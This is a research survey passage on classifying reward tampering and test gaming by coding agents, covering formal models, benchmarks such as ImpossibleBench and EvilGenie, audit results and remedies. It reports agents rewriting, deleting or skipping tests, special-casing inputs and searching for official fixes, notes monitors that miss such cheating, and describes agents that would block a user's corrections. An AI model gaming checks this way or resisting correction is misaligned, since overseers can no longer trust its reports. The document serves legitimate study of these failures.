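Their experiments show why the labels are easy to apply in a simulation. An agent searches a grid for a tile that gives reward, and a blue tile alters one part of the reward process. In one version, the blue tile replaces the reward signal with a huge number, about 10^16. In another, it changes the reward mapping so that every state earns the maximum. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently moved to the blue tile. Afterwards they got the maximum reward wherever they moved, so a record of moves and rewards would look much the same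 in both versions. The researchers know which part the agent corrupted because they wrote the code behind the tile.

Majha and colleagues also propose a definition of wirehead-vulnerability meant to work for any model of intelligence. They call an agent *dualistic* if its actions affect only the state, and *partially embedded* if they affect anything else. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if the policies available to it differ from those available to a dualistic one. They based the definition on policies so that it would not depend on how an agent represents its reward internally. The definition leaves out some simple environments.

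The classification still depends on the diagram. In the state model, the tests are part of the state, so a coding agent that can rewrite all of them is dualistic, and edit A can't be wireheading. In the function and sensor models, the same agent with the same permissions is partially embedded.

The researchers concede that their definition may wrongly cover an agent that corrects a human mistake. They find it hard to imagine, though, why an agent with a faulty reward function would want to correct it when no human is involved. Edit G shows one possible reason, since correcting the one wrong test raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7. But an agent that could also make edit A would gain more from that, so the incentive leads to the correction only when the agent's options are limited.

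### What the scores leave out

If whoever set up the shop task had declared in advance that its reward function was the tests and the scoring script as they stood, the function model would be the right one. If they had instead declared it to be a program that takes the whole folder and runs the tests it finds, the state model would be right.

If they had said "the scoring script alone", that would not be enough to establish the sensor model, because one could still treat the test runner as a fixed sensor that reports accurately on the whole folder. Edit A would then move the agent to a state with a better report, which is gaming again. To rule out this reading, we need to know the intended reward, which in the shop depends on c and not on p. The sensor is therefore supposed to track the code, and the tests are part of the sensor.

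A different intended reward could make the edit harmless. *Defining AI wireheading*, a forum post, describes wireheading as taking control of a measuring system instead of optimising the property it measures. It calls wireheading "in the eye of the beholder" because sometimes the measurement is the goal, as when two AIs compete for the highest score in a game. If the shop task were a contest to get ten passes by any means, edit A would be a good move.

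The intended reward can't be worked out from the scores either. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a result of this kind for what they call a corrupt reward MDP. Each state s has a true reward, r(s), and an observed reward, which is C_s(r(s)). The corruption function C gives the observed reward for each state and true reward. For the shop, the rewards are:

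| State | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code, original tests | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Faulty code, edit A | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Repaired code, original tests | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Repaired code, edit A | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All four observed rewards are corrupt. The mistaken test 10, which the agent never touched, causes the corruption with the original tests, and the agent causes it after edit A. The corruption function represents both in the same way, as Everitt and colleagues intend. Their examples include a badly specified boat race, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. They say the source of the corruption is unimportant in the standard version of their model. They measure an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. An agent that makes edit A when it could have repaired the code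 loses 0.3. Someone who only wants to know how much damage an edit did can use regret without choosing between the three models.

Their proof that the true reward is unlearnable uses a mirror image. Take any true reward function r, with values from 0 to 1, and any corruption function C. Now define

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The observed reward in the mirrored version is C⁻_s(r⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = C_s(r(s)), the same as in the original. In the mirrored shop, the faulty code has a true reward of 0.3 and the repaired code 0, yet all four observed scores are unchanged. A policy's true rewards in the two versions add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Therefore, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

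The result assumes that any corruption is possible, which is a very weak assumption. Anyone who has read the shop's specification can reject the mirror image immediately. Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can sometimes learn the true reward if it gets evidence about a state while in a different one. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. If it can observe each state's reward only while in that state, and it sees a 0 in the first and a 1 in the second, three combinations of true rewards remain possible. If it gets the same report about both rewards in each state, only one remains.

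A reviewer who compares the shop's code with the specification, and whom the agent's edits can't affect, provides this sort of evidence. The reviewer could show that the score of 1.0 is wrong and should be 0.7. But the score is wrong under the function model, the state model and the sensor model, so the label would be as uncertain as before.

### Rules for drawing the boundary

Without a declaration, one might look for a rule that places the boundary correctly. One candidate is that a reward function should be easy to query. This counts against the sensor model for the shop's ten tests, but it doesn't distinguish the function model from the state model, because the state model's reward function takes the whole folder as input and people can run it on any folder they like. The rule would also split some test suites, putting a test that fetches an exchange rate outside the reward function and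 the rest of the same file inside it.

Write access is easier to check, since a computer records who may change each file. But if we counted everything the agent can change as part of the state, and only the rest as the reward function, the agent could never tamper with the reward function. Even edit C, which rewrites the scoring script, would be gaming.

A more promising approach is to define tampering as changing something without *permission*. But coding agents often have permission to write to a whole folder simply because that was the easiest way to set up the task, which is weak evidence that the user agreed to let them change the tests. This definition therefore still depends on what the user was relying on.

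Some experiments give the agent access to everything and still make clear what counts as tampering. In the simulated world of *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, and moving the other corrupts all later feedback. Pushing the blocks is clearly tampering, even without a rule about access, because the designers specified which objects hold the feedback.

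The 2021 definition already relies on a designer to declare which tiles of the grid hold the reward function. Designers of coding tasks can make a similar declaration. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) do so in *Who Grades the Agent?* by stating that a trusted grader, outside the environment where the agent's code runs, holds the expected answers and decides the score.

Declarations have two weaknesses. First, a coding task may have several designers, including whoever wrote the tests, whoever built the grading framework and whoever decided to train on the result, and they may disagree about what the reward function is. Second, no experiment on the agent could prove a declaration wrong, because the three models are equivalent. A company embarrassed by edit A could announce afterwards that its reward function had always been "run whatever tests are in the folder", which would reclassify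 the tampering as gaming. A declaration is therefore worth much more if the designer makes it before the agent starts.

### Labelling an edit by what the changed part does

Another option is to classify an edit by what the changed part does, rather than by where the tests belong in the formal model. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, another forum post, distinguishes tampering with the reward function's input, with the reward function, and with the reward signal that goes into the learning algorithm. These labels suit an edit to the scoring script or to the place where the computer stores the reward, but classifying a test edit still requires deciding which part a test is. Africa and Ting describe wireheading more broadly, as interfering with how rewards are "computed or observed", so their label covers edit A in both the function model and the sensor model.

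Wang and colleagues, who audited agents that rewrite their own supporting software, give each bad edit two labels. One is the role of the part where the problem occurs:

- *Execution* runs a version of the agent.
- *Evaluation* turns its output into scores or judgements.
- *Selection* decides which versions to keep.
- *Recording* stores results and decisions.
- *Propagation* passes material on to later rounds.

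The other label is which of seven obligations the change violates. For example, if a change overwrites a computed score, the role is recording and the violated obligation is that a record should match what it represents. The researchers require that both labels can be decided by comparing the software before and after the change, without considering the agent's intentions or whether it benefited.

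For the shop, the role label removes part of the dispute. Tests and scoring scripts both turn the code's behaviour into a score, so edits A and C both concern evaluation, and it no longer matters whether the tests are a function or a sensor. But one edit can still violate several obligations. Edit A makes the measurement misleading. If the tests were protected files, it also violates the integrity of a protected object, and if there was a procedure for revising tests, it may violate procedural integrity as well. Comparing the files before and after won't show whether the tests were protected, so the designer has to say.

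Wang and colleagues tested how well language models can apply these labels. They had a model, GPT 5.6 Sol, plant pairs of edits in real changes that three self-improving systems had made to their own software. The edits in each pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. In one task, the model acting as auditor saw the full change, the earlier version of the files and a marked edit, and had to decide whether the edit was tampering and, if so, label it.

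Claude Opus 5 recognised tampering most accurately, at 90.4%. It named the right role for 47.6% of the tampering edits and the right obligation for 49.5%. No other model that worked from a prompt alone did better than 50.1% on roles or 52.3% on obligations. Random guessing got 10.7% on roles and 8.0% on obligations.

These figures depend on the scoring, which gave an auditor zero for both labels if it missed a tampering edit. The label scores therefore mix failures to notice tampering with failures to classify it. This hardly affects the best auditor. Its other results imply that it missed at most about one tampering edit in ten, so counting only the edits it caught would raise its label scores to a little over half. The effect is larger for the random baseline, which flags only about half of the edits as tampering. It then picks the right role one time in five and the right obligation one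 time in seven, so it scores roughly 10% and 7%. On the edits it flags, it scores about 20% and 14%, which are the fairer figures for comparison.

False alarms don't lower a model's label scores. A small model that the researchers trained for the job got the highest role score, 51.5%, although it barely did better than chance at telling tampering from harmless edits.

Overlap between the categories may partly explain the gap between spotting an edit and labelling it. The "correct" obligation is the one GPT 5.6 Sol was instructed to violate. A planted edit that resembled edit A could easily violate two or three obligations at once, and an auditor that named another of them would lose the point for a reasonable answer.

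The tampering rates reported for real systems come from the predictions of a single model, GPT 5.6 Luna. The researchers chose it largely because it was cheap, and they checked a sample of its predictions by hand. Its false-alarm rate on planted edits was 6.3%. At that rate, a round of ten harmless edits would produce at least one false finding about 48% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The false-alarm rate on real edits is probably lower, because the planted edits were designed to resemble tampering and most real edits are not. False alarms raise the reported rates and missed tampering lowers them, so they are rough estimates.

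Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best version in each run to see whether tampering persisted. The final best version had inherited an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, which both ran for 80 to 100 rounds. Some of these findings dated from the first ten rounds. The average was 0.3 in AFlow, whose runs lasted no more than 20 rounds. We would expect tampering to persist if these systems keep whatever scores well and nobody removes the bad edits. But a false alarm about an early edit would persist in the same way, because later versions inherit the edit.

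The systems also seemed to tamper in different places. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, recording for 30% in DGM, and execution for 42% in ADAS. These breakdowns use role labels from GPT 5.6 Luna, which had to find the edits itself in the audit. When it had to do the same with planted edits, it found the edit and named its role correctly only 40.2% of the time, and nearly half of its role labels were wrong among the edits it found. A different auditor could well produce quite different breakdowns for the same systems.

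## How the edits agents have made would be classified

Researchers have caught agents making edits much like the seven in the shop example. Most of the experiments were evaluations that gave no reward, so the edits in them are classified as if the score had been a training reward.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong and colleagues made ImpossibleBench by altering the tests in SWE-bench Verified and in LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems. A *one-off* change puts one wrong expected value in the tests. A *conflicting* change adds a test that expects a different answer to the same input, so no ordinary program can pass both. A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any change that the official fix or an empty fix could still pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They didn't check the 103 LiveCodeBench problems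 because they had no official solutions for them. A program that follows the specification should fail the altered tests, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

The experiments covered eight models from 2025. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only three (2.9%) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 on 49%.

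These rates mix test edits with cheating that leaves the tests alone. Another model sorted the successful attempts into four kinds:

- changing the tests
- returning a value that counts as equal to anything
- counting calls, so that the same input gets a different answer the second time
- special-casing, where the program recognises a test's input and returns what the test expects

Only the first is a test edit. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their successes, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Combining these shares with the overall rates gives a rough estimate of test editing alone. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 40% of the tasks or more by changing tests, and GPT-5 somewhere between 8% and 31%. GPT-5 cheated slightly more often overall but edited tests less. (The estimate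 is rough because the shares pool two agent setups and the rates come from one.)

All four versions of the instructions tested on LiveCodeBench told the model in capitals not to modify the tests, but they differed in what they said about flawed tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest versions. When the instructions told them to stop and explain any flaw they found, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. But the models in that experiment could only submit code, so they could not have edited a test. On SWE-bench, where they could edit tests, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The large effect of wording therefore concerns gaming, and the evidence that wording reduces test edits is much weaker.

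Restricting access to the tests separated the two kinds of cheating more clearly. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented test edits, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Models could still cheat by special-casing the tests or returning a value that compares equal to anything.

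More recent models have cheated on the same LiveCodeBench problems without editing the tests. *Truthgate* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task, so their rates across the one-off and conflicting versions combined were 21.7%, 2.8% and 1.7%. Every pass came from special-casing. No agent left an edited test behind, although all of them could write to the test file. The problems are short and the models come from one company, so the result is weak evidence about large repositories, where Zhong and colleagues found far more cheating.

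### What an edit detector finds

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of them solvable, in a folder with a file of test cases and a script that ran them. The agents could edit both files. The first detector flags any change to either file. The second runs up to ten held-out test cases that the agent never sees. The third is a language model that reads the problem and the submitted program. A person then reviewed everything that any detector flagged.

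The researchers ran three commercial coding agents on the problems: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Only Gemini modified or deleted test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it modified the test script once and deleted it five times (the paper gives six in one place). Its program was correct in each of these cases. The deletions came after the tests had passed, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to clean up its own test scripts. They classed the deletions as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, because deleting the script did not help the agent pass.

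The modification was counted as reward hacking. Gemini's first test run had failed, and in its reasoning it attributed the failure to how the script handled input and output. Its changes also removed the time limit on each test. The submitted program passed the original script anyway. So every test edit the first detector found was real, but none of them let an incorrect program pass.

The comparison between the judges and human review doesn't show whether a language model can recognise a test edit. It covered 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, neither of which had edited a test file, and the judge never saw the test files. People confirmed 12 cases of cheating or similar misbehaviour among these submissions. GPT-5, acting as judge, missed two of them and raised three false alarms. Zhong and colleagues did include test edits when they tried language models as monitors. Those monitors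 caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One monitor missed a case of cheating because the agent justified its change as backward compatibility.

The held-out tests misclassified some programs. A few honest ones failed a test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, and three of Claude Code's programs passed every test with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem.

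### Categories built around training

*The Verification Horizon* took its agents' tasks from training data, so it is the study closest to the setting that Everitt and Hutter's definitions assume. An automated review found that Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo model changed the tests or expected outputs (test-oracle tampering) in 3.69% of its attempts and the surrounding machinery (evaluation-harness tampering) in 8.25%. That machinery includes the test runner's settings, time limits, and the choice of which tests to run.

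Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests succeeded 47.3% of the time, and those in which it tampered with the machinery succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The paper attributes the lower rates to earlier work that had made the training environment harder to exploit. Agents may also tamper more on tasks they are already failing, in which case the comparison can't show whether the edits raised or lowered the score.

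Both categories depend on where a change is made, not on what it does. The paper's example of test-oracle tampering is an agent that recalled an instruction not to modify tests, then added a new file to the test folder to reproduce a bug. It changed no existing test. The paper calls such behaviours "hacking-susceptible", which describes this case more accurately than "tampering".

*FrogNano* uses a rubric of 17 codes. For most of them, a language model labels whether the behaviour was *present* and whether it could have been *effective*, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the reward. Loosening a test counts as present, but it can be effective only if the grader keeps the edited file instead of replacing it. Other codes cover skipped tests, changes to the test runner and attempts to download the official fix.

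The developers applied the rubric to 2,499 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Simple rules flagged 546 attempts as suspicious, and a panel of three language models confirmed 31 of them, about 1.2% of all attempts. The paper elsewhere gives rates of 2.5% and 3.07%, so the rate is probably between 1% and 3%. In most confirmed cases, the agent loosened tests in files that the grader replaces. The paper says that no attempt succeeded because of hacking, but it also describes a case it calls effective, in which the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub and received the full reward.

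### The edits by category

The table classifies the seven shop edits and the main kinds of edit in these studies under the function, sensor and state models. "Function" means reward-function tampering and "Input" means RF-input tampering. The classifications in the boundary rows depend on the assumptions that the edit raises the score and that the user relied on the agent to leave the grading files alone.

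| Turns on | Edit | Function model | Sensor model | State model | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C: scoring script always returns 1.0 | Function | Function | Function | The user relied on the script |
| Nothing | F, and other changes to tests that the grader replaces | None | None | None | The grader uses its own copy |
| Nothing | Test script deleted after the tests pass | None | None | None | The deletion leaves the score alone |
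| Nothing | Cheating that edits no grading file | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming | The grading files are unchanged |
| Boundary | A, and other loosened tests that the grader keeps | Function | Input | Gaming | Where the designer put the tests |
| Boundary | B: failing tests deleted | Function | Input | Gaming | Where the designer put the tests |
| Boundary | Failing tests skipped | Function | Input | Gaming or function | Where the tests belong, and where the skip is |
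| Boundary | Runner settings or time limits changed | Function | Input | Function | Whether the runner is part of the sensor |
| Boundary | D: results file overwritten | Function | Input | Function | Whether the file is an input or an intermediate value |
| Permission | E: trivial tests written on request | Feedback or none | Input or none | Gaming or none | Whether the user relied on tests that could fail |
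| Permission | G, and corrections of planted errors | Function or none | Input or none | None | Whether the user ruled out changes to tests |
| Permission | Expected value updated after a requested change in behaviour | Function or none | Input or none | None | Whether the request covers the tests |

The three models agree on edit C only as long as the scoring script stays in the reward function.

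Edit E is the only one of the seven that looks like feedback tampering. The agent supplies the tests and the grader builds the reward function from them, so they correspond to the data D_t in Everitt and Hutter's reward modelling. This resembles the city system that fills in its own web form, except that here the user asked the agent to write the tests. The edit is tampering if the user relied on the tests being able to fail, as most people who ask for tests do. *FrogNano* has a code for tests that cannot fail, but classifies them as a problem of honest reporting, not reward hacking. Its example is a check that every number in a list is either at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number.

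The row for cheating that edits no grading file covers both special-casing and searching for the official answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel, in a read-only environment without a network connection. Nearly every model searched for the official fix, in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine, although Gui had removed it. An explicit rule against such behaviour doesn't make it tampering. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which used ImpossibleBench problems, the instructions prohibited both special-casing and changes to tests. An agent that special-cased an input broke a rule, but its behaviour still counts as gaming.

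### A skipped test

Suppose the agent marks tests 7 to 10 in the shop repository as skipped. If the runner leaves skipped tests out of the total, the results file shows 6 of 6 and the score rises from 0.6 to 1.0, as it does after edit B. If the runner keeps them in the total, the file shows 6 of 10 and the score stays at 0.6. In that case, the skip is no more tampering than edit F under any of the three models. A scorer that uses only the runner's exit code will usually return 1.0, because most runners do not report a skip as a failure.

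If the score does rise, the next question is where the skip is. The agent can put a marker in the test file or change the runner's settings so that the runner never selects the test. *The Verification Horizon* lists skips as evidence of test-oracle tampering, but its example of evaluation-harness tampering is also a skip. In that example, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned to add a marker that would skip tests on versions of the underlying software that lacked a feature.

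Whether an agent edits the test oracle or the evaluation harness changes the formal label only in the state model, where a marker in a test file is gaming and a change to the runner's settings is reward-function tampering. The tests and the runner both belong to the reward function in the function model and to the sensor in the sensor model, so the location of the edit doesn't change the label in those two models.

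Whether the edit was permitted can matter as well. The qutebrowser skip may have been ordinary maintenance, since a test of a feature can't give a useful result on a system without that feature. *The Verification Horizon* says that reviewers need to distinguish harness changes from legitimate adjustments of this kind. In the shop, skipping tests 7 to 10 hides real faults, because repairing the code for foreign orders no longer changes the results, just as after edit B. If a skip covered only a service missing from the training machine, the results of the other tests would still depend on the code.

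*FrogNano* counts a skip only if the agent adds it to a test that was already in the repository. This sensibly excludes the agent's own scratch tests, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether a skip fits the user's wishes.

### An expected value changed to match the code's output

When an agent replaces an expected value with whatever its code returns, we first check whether the grader uses the edited file. If the grader restores the original, the edit belongs with edit F. Otherwise, we need to know whether the new value is right.

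One case from ImpossibleBench shows how similar a falsification and a correction can look. Zhong and colleagues had planted an error in a test for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test checked that copying an object also produced a new version of a class stored inside it, when the copy should refer to the same class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and added a comment explaining why. The new check matched both the code and the intended behaviour, as edit G does in the shop. Zhong and colleagues counted the edit as cheating because the instructions prohibited changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the reported cheats in ImpossibleBench were corrections like this one, and call them "arguably desirable".

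*FrogNano* distinguishes the two by asking whether the official fix would make the new check true. In one of its examples, a function in the mathematics library SymPy used to raise an error when it received no arguments, and the official fix removed the error. An agent changed the test to expect a value instead, which the paper counts as adapting the test, not weakening it. In the shop, a program that meets the whole specification can serve as the official fix. It fails the edited tests 7, 8 and 9 but passes the edited test 10, so this method identifies the three bad changes in edit A and accepts the good one. The method requires a reference program, which someone using a coding agent for ordinary work seldom has.

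The check can't distinguish a falsification from an honest mistake. An agent may misread the specification, write code that follows its misreading, and then update the test to agree. *FrogNano* reports that about five of its judgements were borderline cases of this kind. Everitt and Hutter's definitions don't depend on the agent's intent, so if the user was relying on the tests, the mistaken update is tampering in the function and sensor models, just like a deliberate one. Measurement tampering, as Roger and colleagues define it, has to be purposeful, so it would exclude the mistake.

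If the new value in an edited test is right, the edit's classification depends on whether the agent had permission to make it. The ImpossibleBench instructions prohibited changes to tests, so the scikit-learn correction is reward-function tampering in the function model and RF-input tampering in the sensor model. In the state model, the correction only violates an instruction, because the reward function is unchanged and the user should have wanted the higher score.

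*Truthgate* describes a small pilot in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on tasks where one test contradicted another. When the instructions didn't mention changes to tests, the model edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs. It disclosed the edit in its report every time, for example by describing it as fixing a typo. A second version of the instructions prohibited such edits and asked the model to say if the tests could not all pass. With those instructions, the model reported in all 12 runs that it had not finished. Because the researchers changed two things at once, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the prohibition. Although the model disclosed the nine edits, they can't be formally classified until someone decides what the user was relying on.

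## Whether the category predicts which remedy works

A developer who wants an agent to stop rewriting its tests has little use for a category unless it helps them choose a remedy. Everitt and Hutter pair each of their types of tampering with at least one design principle for building an agent that gains nothing from that type. Developers of coding agents mostly rely on simpler measures, such as keeping the tests where the agent can't write to them.

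### Judging the future by today's reward function

The main remedy for reward-function tampering is current-RF optimization. At step k, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions to maximise

R(S_{k+1}; Θ^R_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ^R_m),

where m is the last step. Each future state earns whatever the reward function of that moment pays for it, so changing the function can be profitable. A current-RF agent instead maximises

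R(S_{k+1}; Θ^R_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ^R_k).

An agent that values every future state with its current reward function can't increase its total by replacing that function later. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward.

The table shows what a current-RF agent would expect from various changes to the delivery-charge repository. The agent's expectations depend on which parts the designer counts as the reward function and therefore holds fixed.

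| Change | Intended score | Tests, runner and script held fixed | Only the script held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Code for foreign orders repaired | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same repair, plus a 5-euro charge on orders of exactly 50 euros | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A: four expected values changed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B: four tests deleted | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C: script always returns 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
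| D: results file overwritten | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| G: test 10 corrected | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the designer holds everything from the tests to the script fixed, edits A to D are worth no more than doing nothing, and the agent can only do better by working on the code. If the designer models the tests as the function's input and freezes only the script, edits A, B and D are worth 1.0 again and the remedy stops only edit C. The designer can't use rewards to determine which model is right, because every agent gets the same rewards under both.

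Edit G also gains nothing when the tests are held fixed, so the agent has no reason to correct test 10. It still has a reason to pass that test, and the program that scores best on the original tests charges 5 euros on an order of exactly 50 euros, which the specification forbids. Everitt and Hutter say that their design principles do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function, and test 10 is a small instance of that problem.

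Coding agents don't literally work this way, since a model trained with GRPO doesn't use a reward function to evaluate its plans. But a grader that scores the finished code with the original tests gives edit A the same 0.6 as the table does, so training with that grader wouldn't encourage the edit.

### Agents that resist a user's corrections

A current-RF agent's goal can change when its reward function changes. Suppose the shop job takes two days and the user plans to correct test 10 on the second day. On the first day, the agent evaluates everything by the current tests, so it aims for the wrong charge. After the correction, it will aim for the right one.

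Some agents take this into account when they plan. On the first day, such an agent can predict that the corrected test will lead it to remove the 5-euro charge, and that the result will score 0.9 instead of 1.0 by today's tests. It loses 0.1 if the user fixes the test, so it has a reason to prevent the fix, perhaps by not mentioning the flaw. Everitt and Hutter call these agents TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. In the version of their grid where the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, a TI-considering agent gathers rocks and avoids the user, who would correct the function.

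A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would make all its later decisions by today's tests, so it expects to gain nothing by blocking the correction. The agent writes the wrong charge on the first day and removes it on the second, which wastes some effort but leaves the user in control. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds, as intended.

One advantage of an agent that resists changes to its reward function is that it also guards against accidental ones. If a colleague of the user's broke the test suite by mistake, a TI-considering agent would have a reason to prevent the damage, while a TI-ignoring agent would not. Everitt and Hutter say that the choice depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's freedom to make changes.

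The learning algorithm may determine whether an agent is TI-considering or TI-ignoring, even if no one deliberately chooses between them. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses of SARSA and Q-learning, two standard methods for estimating how much reward each action will lead to. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants may be TI-considering by nature. Q-learning learns from the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, and may be TI-ignoring.

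Both results depend on assumptions that a test suite can easily violate. One is that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the shop's release system publishes the code whenever its tests pass, the tests also affect what customers pay. An agent whose current reward depends on publication could then gain by editing the tests, even though it never judges its work by the edited versions.

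### Remedies for tampering with inputs and feedback

For RF-input tampering, one remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. In the shop, a history-based reward function could withhold the reward for test passes that came after the agent changed the expected value in test 7. If some fixed course of action reliably completes a task, there is a history-based function that gives reward only while the agent follows it. Everitt and Hutter concede that this has little practical use, because programming that course of action directly would usually be easier.

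The remedy doesn't work for edit C, because once the agent has replaced the scoring script, the function that would have withheld the reward no longer runs. Everitt and Hutter therefore combine history-based rewards with one of the remedies for reward-function tampering. The label matters here because the remedy for input tampering alone would leave the script exposed, and freezing only the script would leave the tests exposed.

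Another remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has made edit A knows that the shop's code still gets foreign orders wrong, even though the results file shows 10 of 10, so a function that reads its beliefs could still award 0.7. This requires a way to interpret the beliefs, and training can change how the agent encodes them. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent that is 90% sure of one state over another may record this as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and as (0.1, 0.9) after it. A reward function that still read the numbers the old way would then reward the opposite behaviour.

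For feedback tampering, they recommend making the learning process *uninfluenceable*, so that the agent's actions can't change which reward function it should expect to learn. In *direct learning*, the agent pursues the intended reward function, Θ^R_*, and treats what the user supplies, including tests, as evidence about that function rather than as its definition.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether the user wants a 50-euro order to ship free. It expects a specification to be right 95% of the time and a test's expected value 90% of the time. The specification says free and test 10 says 5 euros, so the odds in favour of free delivery are

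(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 2.1,

a probability of about 68%. If the agent now makes edit G, test 10 agrees with the specification, but the agent wrote the new value itself and has learned nothing. The probability should stay at 68%. An agent that mistook its own edit for the user's would calculate odds of 19 × 9 = 171, a probability above 99%.

Edit E, in which the agent writes ten trivial tests, fails for the same reason, because tests the agent invented are no evidence of what the user wants. But the designer has to tell the agent where each piece of data comes from and how reliable it is. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. Everitt and Hutter also warn that an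 agent that only wants better information may get it by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

A *counterfactual* agent instead pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the shop, that policy might be to read the files and wait. Edit A is worthless to this agent, because the tests would have kept their original values if it had waited. But the agent may also ignore genuine corrections. If the user fixes test 10 because the agent pointed out the mistake, the fix would not have happened had the agent waited, so the agent keeps working to the wrong value.

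### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* proposes a remedy that doesn't require the designer to say which part of the system is the reward function. A supervisor rates actions by their long-term consequences, and the agent tries to get the highest rating at each step without planning for later ones. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training adjusts the policy using only that rating.

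Suppose the agent is equally likely to repair the code, which the supervisor rates 1, or to tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating is recorded next. If the agent always received a rating for the action it took, tampering would earn 10 and the repair 1. With separate queries, the average rating is

- (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 for the repair, and
- (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 for tampering.

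The repair leads by 1, as it would without tampering, because the false 10 reaches both kinds of query equally often and cancels out. The paper proves that if the corruption adds the same amount whatever the query is, the expected update to the policy is the same as with uncorrupted ratings.

Edit A breaks that assumption. Suppose the grader rates a query by running the code it would produce against whatever tests are in the folder, and each attempt starts with a fresh folder. The agent makes edit A with probability p and otherwise repairs the code. A query about edit A would leave the code faulty, and faulty code scores 0.6 on the original tests and 1.0 on the edited ones. Repaired code scores 0.9 and 0.7. The average ratings are

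- 0.6 + 0.4p for edit A, and
- 0.9 − 0.2p for the repair.

The repair leads when p is below one half, and above that training favours edit A. With edit C, the repair leads by 0.3 × (1 − p), so it stays ahead unless the agent tampers every time. If the tests and the script are both part of the reward function, A and C are the same kind of tampering, but this remedy handles C much better than A. Its success depends on whether an edit favours the action that produced it. The paper calls actions favoured by their own edits *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledges that they violate its assumption. Its researchers suspect that the method still works if the agent rarely takes such actions, as it does here when p is small.

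The experiments used REALab, the simulated world where the agent's job is to collect apples and feedback is stored in movable blocks. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, model tampering only through these blocks, with no separate model of tampering with the function that computes feedback. They argue that altering this function is no different from altering its output at every step, if the agent observes the same feedback either way.

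In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
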